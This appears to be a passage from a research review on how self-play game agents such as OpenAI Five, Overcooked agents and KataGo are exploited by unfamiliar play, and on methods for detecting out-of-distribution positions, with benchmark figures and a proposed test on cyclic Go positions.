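OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days to find out how exploitable it was (OpenAI, 2019). It won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before play began. Excluding those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

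According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, players worked together to list the bot's weaknesses, but 459 games passed before anyone won. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that nobody found an exploit that was easy to carry out.

One team nevertheless won ten games in a row. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* attributes this to consistent split-pushing, which means attacking in different parts of the map instead of fighting as a group. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so this team had probably found a reliable strategy. OpenAI Five had stopped learning by then, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out, so the same strategy could keep working.

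Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, so split-pushing, a familiar human tactic, may have been rare in its self-play games. Nobody appears to have counted how often it occurred.

OpenAI (2018) reports that people had also won a game in an exhibition match the year before, after the audience deliberately chose unfavourable heroes for the program. In a normal game, an opponent can't choose the program's heroes. Poor heroes are a handicap in themselves, so the loss doesn't show that the program misjudged unfamiliar positions.

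The public games were a limited search for weaknesses. They allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, so opponents could not surprise the program with one it had never played against. No one seems to have trained an exploiter against it either. But OpenAI later trained a second version from scratch, which won more than 98% of its games against the first. If the two sides of the map are equally good, the first version's exploitability was therefore at least 0.48, out of a maximum of 0.5. The second version was a stronger player overall, so its wins are not evidence about how the first handled unfamiliar positions.

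### Cooking with an unfamiliar partner

In a cooperative game, a partner can cause trouble without trying to. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studies this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then put it on a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points, and a game lasts 400 time steps.

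Carroll and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. The first trained with copies of itself or in a population of three agents. The second trained with a program that imitated human players, built from about eight recorded human games in each of five kitchens. For testing, they built another imitation program from the remaining recordings and used it as a stand-in for a human partner.

Agents trained by self-play scored extremely well when paired with copies of themselves. They scored much worse with the simulated human, and struggled to match a program that only imitated people. Agents trained with the human model scored much better, but not as well as an agent that had trained with the simulated human itself.

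The advantage was smaller with 60 real people, who, unlike the simulated human, could adapt to an awkward partner. The agents trained with the human model did better than both other types in three kitchens and about as well as the better of those in the remaining two. Their overall lead was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01 over self-play and *p* < 0.01 over the population).

Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 recordings from their main result. Some were incomplete, and many came from the participants most like exploiters, who seemed to be testing where the agents would fail. With all 41 included, the lead over self-play fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06).

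The agents seemed to fail because their training had not covered some situations. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot. When a human partner filled the bottom one, the agent waited uselessly by the top pot for a soup to be served. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents acted as if their partners would always walk in a fixed direction, and they kept colliding with people who went the other way.

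But wrong expectations can cause losses even in familiar positions. Suppose an agent chooses a route that earns 8 points if its partner cooperates perfectly and 1 point if the partner makes a mistake. Knowing both results doesn't help if the agent wrongly assumes that its partner will always choose well, because it also needs to know how likely the mistake is.

Carroll and colleagues tested this with a planning program that calculated a nearly optimal joint plan from whatever position arose. The program used no training data, so positions missing from training could not explain its failures. In the two kitchens where they could run it, it still did much worse with the simulated human than with a copy of itself, largely because it planned for a partner that moved optimally. Giving it an exact model of its partner improved the score, but an inexact model could leave the pair stuck in endless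 loops.

For the trained agents, the two explanations are harder to separate. The imitation program acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so it may help only because it leads to more varied positions. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, because training in a population should also add variety but did not solve the problem. However, a population of three similar agents is a weak test, and Carroll and colleagues accept that much more varied training might recover most of the lost performance.

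*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners that followed deliberately different conventions, then tested it with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, this agent was the only one of four to beat the average score of people paired with an expert human. Of 5,000 observations recorded in games with the 25 participants, 2,349 could be matched to a single convention with a probability above 50%, and the rest had no clear match.

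Training with varied partners still leaves out some human behavior if those partners all want the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with such a group. When a human wanted to make tomato soup, the agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless.

OpenAI Five seems to be an exception, because it could play alongside humans after training only with copies of itself. However, each of its heroes may contribute through individual skill, as Carroll and colleagues point out, while two cooks in a narrow kitchen constantly depend on each other.

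### A possible counterexample in Generals.io

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play an online strategy game. Players build armies on a grid and try to capture each other's general, with most of the map hidden. The training included very little to widen the range of positions the agent saw. It used no human games, and the agent played only against its current version, whereas AlphaStar had a league of opponents.

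They ran the finished network on the game's public one-on-one ladder for two months without further training. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%). The table shows its results against humans.

| Opponent's rating | Games | Agent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 346 | 88.4% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 84.3% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 79.7% |
| 100 or more | 158 | 69.6% |

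Its 192 losses to humans were more frequent against stronger opponents, as would be expected from ordinary differences in skill. Anyone who had found a reliable exploit should have won most of their later games, but none of the 24 opponents with at least ten rated games won more than they lost. The most successful of them won 9 of 21. A player whom the community regards as the best ever won 67 of 256.

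This is evidence against the idea that plain self-play always leaves weaknesses that good players can easily find, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent has no weaknesses. Straka and colleagues did not sort the losses by tactic, so a few may have come from unusual play, and they did not train an exploiter. KataGo also had an excellent record against humans before an exploiter revealed its weakness to loops.

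Each game of Generals.io has a new random map, which may help by adding variety, much as dice do in backgammon. The deployed network is also an average of many successive versions, and Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging preserves replies to opponents that the latest version no longer meets. The average beat the latest version, but they did not test it separately against unusual play. An earlier Generals.io project found that self-play without extra rewards led to an overly aggressive, exploitable strategy.

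### How unfamiliar the positions were

Only the robotics study measured how far an exploiter moved its victim away from normal play. The other cases rely on knowledge of the training set-up, indirect measurements or guesses.

| Case | Unfamiliar element | Basis for calling it unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Contorted bodies | Activations, compared with games against one ordinary opponent |
| One-on-one Dota 2 bot | Early magic wand | Known from the list of items allowed in training |
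| One-on-one Dota 2 bot | Long chases by creeps | Assumed |
| OpenAI Five | Split-pushing | Assumed |
| Overcooked | Human routes and choice of pots | Observed habits of the agents, and their poor predictions of human moves |
| Generals.io | Any unusual human tactics | Not examined |

In Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues used the self-play agents to predict what people would do, and the agents often assigned almost no probability to the moves people actually made. An unexpected move can still lead to a familiar position, so this doesn't show how often people took the agents outside their training data.

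These measurements also have no common scale, so we can't tell whether a contorted robot is further from its victim's training data than a human cook is from the training data of a self-play agent. A better study would save every position from a victim's training and measure how far each test position is from the nearest saved one. It could then check whether the victim makes more mistakes as that distance grows, using opponents that had not trained to exploit it. The robot games would be a practical place to start, because Gleave and colleagues needed only about eight hours on four processor cores to train an exploiter. However, researchers would have to train new victims to save their positions.

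## Detecting unfamiliar positions and uncertain values

A detector could flag positions unlike those a program learned from. The program could then search longer or play more safely, even if nobody had found the weakness beforehand.

### Chance and lack of data

The value estimate alone can't show whether a position is unfamiliar. An estimate of 50% may mean that similar training games split evenly, or that the network has learned nothing useful about such positions. Researchers call uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data *aleatoric*, and uncertainty that comes from a lack of data *epistemic*.

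The rules of Go involve no chance, but self-play programs choose some moves at random, so games from the same position can end differently. Suppose Black wins half of them. The estimate of Black's chance of winning has a standard error of 5 percentage points after 100 games and 0.5 after 10,000. The extra games reduce the epistemic uncertainty about Black's chance of winning, but the aleatoric uncertainty about the next game stays the same because each player is still equally likely to win it.

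In positions with large loops, KataGo's estimated win probability of more than 99% implies almost no doubt about the result, but few training games support that estimate. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) measures epistemic uncertainty as the variance among predictions that are all consistent with the training data. If two networks could both fit KataGo's data, but one rated a loop as safe and the other rated it as lost, the epistemic uncertainty would be high however confident either network was.

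### Distance from the training data

A density model, such as the one that Gleave and colleagues fitted to their robots' activations, estimates how unusual a position is. Its input is a list of numbers *x* that describe the position, either the board itself or the network's activations. A simple relative, the Mahalanobis distance, needs only the average μ of these numbers in the training data and their covariance Σ, which records how they vary together:

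$$z = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The score is 4.2 if both equal 2, but 80 if one is 2 and the other is −2, even though neither value is unusual by itself.

The result depends heavily on the choice of *x*. Changing one stone to break a large loop hardly changes the raw board, so a detector that uses the board would give the positions before and after the change nearly the same score. A detector that uses activations can only separate positions that the network represents differently. If a doomed loop produced the same activations as an ordinary safe group, the detector would score it as familiar. The two channels that Wang and colleagues found at layer 26 respond to loops, but nobody has shown that the channels' values in these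 positions are unusual.

The opposite approach is to record exactly which positions the program has trained on. In his bachelor's thesis, *Exploration When Everything Looks New*, Vadocz (2024) tried this with an AlphaZero-style program for Tak, a two-player board game without chance. He converted each position into a short code, or *hash*, and recorded the codes. After a few random moves, nearly every position was new. He also tried SimHash, which tends to give similar positions the same code. It soon marked most of a set of early positions as already seen, although he had removed all of them from the data.

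Go would present the same dilemma. An exact record would flag almost every move after the opening, while a looser record might not distinguish an intact loop from a broken one. Unfamiliar positions also don't always lead to errors. KataGo plays well in mirror games, which its training data almost certainly lacks.

### Disagreement between networks

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random parameters, often on different samples of the data. Each network evaluates the position, and the variance of their estimates measures the disagreement:

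$$\sigma^2(s) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(v_m(s)-\bar v(s)\right)^2$$

Here *M* is the number of networks, *v<sub>m</sub>*(*s*) is the estimate from network *m*, and *v̄*(*s*) is the average. If five networks give 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.4, the average is 0.2, the variance is 0.272 and the standard deviation is about 0.52. That much disagreement would be a strong warning sign. If all five gave 0.2, the average would be the same but the variance would be zero.

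Running five large networks takes five times as much computing as running one. A method that needs less computing uses one network with several value outputs, or heads, and trains each head on its own *bootstrap sample*, drawn at random from the data with repetition. Each training example has about a 37% chance of being left out of a given sample, so the heads may disagree about a position whose estimated value depends on one or two examples. If the data has no example of a kind of position, any disagreement must come from the heads' different starting parameters or from differences in the rest of their samples. The heads also share most of the network's layers. If those layers represent a safe loop and a doomed loop identically, each head will give both loops the same value.

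Separate networks can share a mistake too. For a position whose true result is *z*, the average squared error of an ensemble has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(v_m-z)^2 = (\bar v-z)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The ensemble can calculate only the last term. Suppose four networks rate a doomed loop at 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, when its correct value is −1. Their average squared error is about 3.9, but the variance of their ratings is only 0.000125. A detector based on disagreement would rate this position among the safest in the game.

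Go programs seem to share their error on loops in this way, since Wu found it in four separately trained programs. He did not publish their estimates, so nobody can calculate the variance, but their agreement would wrongly suggest that the estimates were reliable. In the same online discussion, the team behind the cyclic attack noted that weaknesses in ladders and the Flying Dagger opening were also widespread among Go programs. They suggested that programs with similar learning methods and network designs may learn similar rules of thumb.

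Comparing KataGo's evaluations with those of a second network might help detect misjudged positions if the second network was trained on different data. A different design alone may not be enough, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer also overrated loops. The exploiter's network was less confident than KataGo's in the games between them, and KataGo's later networks judge many of the old cyclic positions correctly. Comparing an old network with a later one would flag such positions, but only for kinds of loop that someone had already added to the training data.

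### Predicting a random network

*Random network distillation* replaces the ensemble with two networks. The target network *g* has random parameters that never change, so its outputs are meaningless. The predictor *u* trains to reproduce those outputs on the positions in the training data. If each network has *K* outputs, the distillation error is

$$\epsilon^2(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(u_i(s)-g_i(s)\right)^2$$

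Suppose the target's two outputs for a familiar position are 0.3 and −0.7, and the predictor gives 0.2 and −0.6. The mean squared error is 0.01. If the target gave the same outputs for an unfamiliar position but the predictor gave 0.9 and 0.1, the error would be 0.5. The calculation doesn't use game results, so the method measures novelty rather than the quality of the value estimate.

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prove that in the idealised case of infinitely wide networks, half the distillation error has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of *K* + 1 networks. That variance depends on the training inputs but not on the answers the networks were trained to give, so the ensemble would disagree just as much if every training game had been recorded with the wrong result. Real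 networks are finite, and the features they learn depend on the results, so the proof is only a rough guide to KataGo.

The predictor may generalize too well. When Vadocz tried random network distillation for Tak, the errors on seen and unseen positions fell at about the same pace. The remaining gap was smaller than the effect of the input's overall magnitude, an irrelevant property that changes as numbers in a mostly empty board description switch from zero to one. He rescaled the inputs in several ways, gave the two networks different designs and changed how often the predictor trained on each position, but none of these changes solved the problem. Other settings might work, but the result shows that success in other tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to board games.

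### A network that predicts its own error

A network can also have an output *e*(*s*) that estimates how wrong its value estimate is. Training compares the value estimate with a target *y*, such as the game's result or the search's value a few turns later, and reduces

$$\left(e(s)-(v(s)-y)^2\right)^2$$

The output then approaches the average squared error for similar positions. KataGo's *Releases* page lists two such outputs in the analysis engine, one for the winning chance and one for the score, and describes them as the network's estimate of its own uncertainty. They take almost no extra computation because the same network produces the value estimate.

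An error head has the same gaps in its training as the value head. In the earlier superko example, the rule turned 10 of 10,000 similar positions from wins into losses, and the network rated all of them at 0.998. The average squared error is about 0.004. If the network can't distinguish the ten lost positions from the others, the error head will predict 0.004 for them too, although their true squared error is 3.99. If the data contains no similar positions, training doesn't determine what the head predicts.

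Shared mistakes in self-play can lower the error estimate further. If both copies of KataGo rate an endangered loop as safe, later search values agree with the first value estimate, and the error head is trained to predict little error in such positions. KataGo's two outputs also estimate short-term error. In the exploiter's games, KataGo's estimated winning chance often stays above 99% until just before the capture, so an accurate short-term error estimate should stay low for most of the attack.

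Error heads also mix the two kinds of uncertainty. They should predict a large error in a complicated capturing race whose result often changes within a few moves, even if KataGo has trained on thousands of such races. A large predicted error is useful for deciding where to search, but it isn't evidence that the position is unfamiliar.

### Carrying uncertainty up the search tree

A program's current position may be familiar even when the moves it is considering lead to unfamiliar ones. An ordinary tree search averages the value estimates of those later positions and discards any information about how reliable the estimates are. Oren and colleagues' method, Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search, carries the uncertainty of the estimates back up the tree along with the values.

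In a game like Go, where the rules are known and only the final result counts, the uncertainty of a move *c* after *N*(*c*) passes is

$$\sigma(c) = \frac{1}{N(c)}\sum_{i=1}^{N(c)} \sigma_v(s_i)$$

where σ<sub>*v*</sub>(*s<sub>i</sub>*) is the standard deviation of the value estimate for the position that pass *i* reached. The formula deliberately doesn't shrink the uncertainty as the number of passes grows, because the same network produced all the estimates and they may share one error.

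The search then replaces the average value *V*(*c*) in its scoring formula with *V*(*c*) + βσ(*c*), where σ(*c*) is the uncertainty. Suppose one move has a value of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.05, while another has a value of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 0.40. An ordinary search ranks the second move higher. With β = −1, the scores are 0.55 and 0.35, so a cautious search ranks the first higher. With β = 1, the scores are 0.65 and 1.15, which widens the second move's lead. This is useful in training because playing the uncertain move produces the missing data.

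Oren and colleagues tested only this exploratory version and proposed the cautious one for later work. One test was Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at a time and must choose correctly in every row to reach the reward. With 30 rows, random choices succeed about once in a billion attempts. Their method solved much larger grids than ordinary AlphaZero could in a reasonable time. It also needed far fewer attempts to write a short program that copies its input to its output. Neither task has an opponent who tries to exploit mistakes.

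In a two-player game, the search also needs a rule for the opponent's turns. Vadocz planned to explore only on the agent's own turns, because there is no reason to expect the opponent to explore too. A defence against exploiters would need a different assumption, because an exploiter steers towards positions that the victim misjudges. A cautious search should therefore closely examine opposing moves that lead to uncertain positions, even if its own network assigns those moves a low probability.

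The calculation only passes up the tree uncertainty that is already in the underlying estimates. Because a learned estimate of uncertainty may be unreliable outside the training data, Oren and colleagues combine it with a separate measure of novelty. Vadocz's version uses the larger of the two. If neither rises when a position contains loops, the search will remain just as confident. When Vadocz tested the method in Tak, the program visited more varied positions but did not play better, although he trained only one to three networks for each setting.

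### Benchmark scores

Researchers have compared detectors mainly on simulated machines with sudden faults. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft and fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs. They then did 20 runs with each of nine kinds of disturbance, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine and altered physics.

The table shows results for six of the detectors, averaged over all nine disturbances. AUROC is the probability that a disturbed moment gets a higher score than a normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The false-alarm column shows the share of normal moments that would set off an alarm if the detector had to catch 95% of disturbed ones. The delay is the number of steps before the first alarm at each detector's own threshold, with a maximum of 334.

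| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Statistics of recent states | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Density of states | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 131.6 |
| Errors in reconstructing states | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |

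The detector with the best AUROC was also the slowest to raise an alarm, because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score it had given on held-out normal data. On average, the other two detectors, which are not in the table, did little or no better than guessing.

Scores varied widely around these averages, depending on the disturbance. For noisy sensors, the best detector reached 0.999. When the physics changed only while the main engine was firing, the best score was 0.636. Delayed sensor readings were also difficult to detect, because each reading was normal apart from its timing. Large loops may resemble this case, since most of their parts look ordinary and only the way they connect is unusual. Scores also depended on the strength of the disturbance. When Mittag and colleagues increased one change to the physics from its weakest to its strongest setting, the best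 detector's score rose from 0.608 to 0.927.

They also found that the choice of comparison can make a detector look better than it is. One detector scored 0.901 when they compared moments after the disturbance with moments before it, but its output also rose towards the end of normal runs. When they compared disturbed and normal runs at the same time step, the score fell to 0.539. A test in Go should likewise compare positions at similar move numbers and with similar leads. Otherwise, researchers might mistake a detector of late, lopsided positions for a detector of loops.

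Other recent work extends these methods without testing them on opponents in board games. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes faulty observations from deeper changes in the environment. Its detector, DEXTER, summarises observations over time and measures how easily random splits isolate them from normal data. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant and colleagues, 2025) models how one state normally leads to the next, and *DEEDEE* (2025) also concerns changes in an environment's dynamics. The detector in *Beyond Penalization* (2026) scores actions by how badly a network reconstructs them. Its AUROC rose with the amount of noise added to the actions, reaching 1.0 at the largest amount.

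The best method in the landing task has no direct equivalent in Go, where the rules determine the board after every move and only the opponent's choice is unpredictable. KataGo could add up the improbability it assigns to each of the opponent's moves, and the exploiter's strange openings would soon produce a high total. But a beginner's moves would too, and KataGo easily beats beginners, so a high total would not reliably identify a dangerous opponent.

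### How many alarms would be real

A detector with good scores can still produce mostly false alarms if the positions it looks for are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of misjudged loops and raises a false alarm in 1% of other positions. If one position in 10,000 contains such a loop, a million positions contain 100, of which the detector catches 90. It also raises 9,999 false alarms among the remaining 999,900 positions. The share of alarms that are real is

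$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.9\%$$

In a game where KataGo makes 125 moves, this detector would raise more than one false alarm on average. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 positions. The ensemble in the landing task had a false-alarm rate of 64.2% at a 95% detection rate. With the same rates in Go, only about one alarm in 6,800 would be real.

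The proportion of real alarms is much higher against an exploiter. If 20% of the positions in an exploiter's games contain a misjudged loop, about 96% of the same detector's alarms are real. The type of opponent is unknown in advance, but repeated alarms in one game would be evidence of an exploiter. They would be weaker evidence than the same number of independent alarms, because successive positions are similar and one harmless oddity can set off a series of alarms.

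### After an alarm

The simplest response is to search longer. This saves some loops, but even searches of a billion visits failed in some positions from the exploiter's games, so more search with the same network isn't always enough. The program could also evaluate the position with a differently trained network, or use an exact search to check whether the opponent can capture a particular group.

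Another option is to give up a few points for safety. In the exploiter's games, KataGo is usually so far ahead that it can make an unnecessary defensive move and still win. If an alarm has a 0.9% chance of being real, ignoring a real one always loses the game, and a defensive move always saves the group, then defending is worthwhile whenever it reduces the winning chance by less than 0.9 percentage points. An alarm that is usually false can therefore still be useful. However, it would have to identify the group in danger, which a single number for the whole board can't do. An ensemble could instead compare its members' predictions of who will own each point.

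Flagged positions could also serve as starting positions for training, where a false alarm wastes only part of a game. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* describes a related method, which returns to uncertain positions in self-play, tries the search's second choices and combines the results of the different continuations. Suppose 10% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions flagged by the detector in the base-rate example. About 0.09% of all games would then start with a misjudged loop, slightly more than the 0.08% share that KataGo's seeding began with. This approach would not require knowing about loops beforehand, but the detector would have to catch 90% of them, and none of the methods above has been shown to do that.

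### A test on cyclic positions

Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these detectors on cyclic positions. None of the defences Tseng and colleagues tried was a detector. The closest evidence is the activation study by Wang and colleagues, who compared a few pairs of positions but did not set an alarm threshold or measure false alarms.

For loops alone, a learned detector is unnecessary, because the procedure for counting cyclic groups described earlier would find every one on the board. Loops would be useful as a test case: researchers could check whether a detector that had never trained on them would have revealed the weakness. They could fit each detector to KataGo's self-play games from before December 2022 and run it on three sets of positions:

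- loops that the 2022 network misjudges, taken from the exploiter's games;
- the same positions with the loop broken, as in Wang and colleagues' pairs;
- ordinary self-play positions with similar move numbers and leads.

If a detector responded equally to the first two sets, it would be reacting to the exploiter's strange style, not to the loop. The third set would give the false-alarm rate. Another set, made up of loops that KataGo judges correctly, would show whether the detector can distinguish misjudged positions from those that are only unusual.

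A detector that works on old games might still fail against a new exploiter, because the original exploiter wasn't trained to evade detection. To test this, researchers would have to connect the detector to KataGo's choice of moves and train a new exploiter against the combined program. That exploiter might find loops that the detector misses, or learn to trigger it so that KataGo wastes moves on defence.
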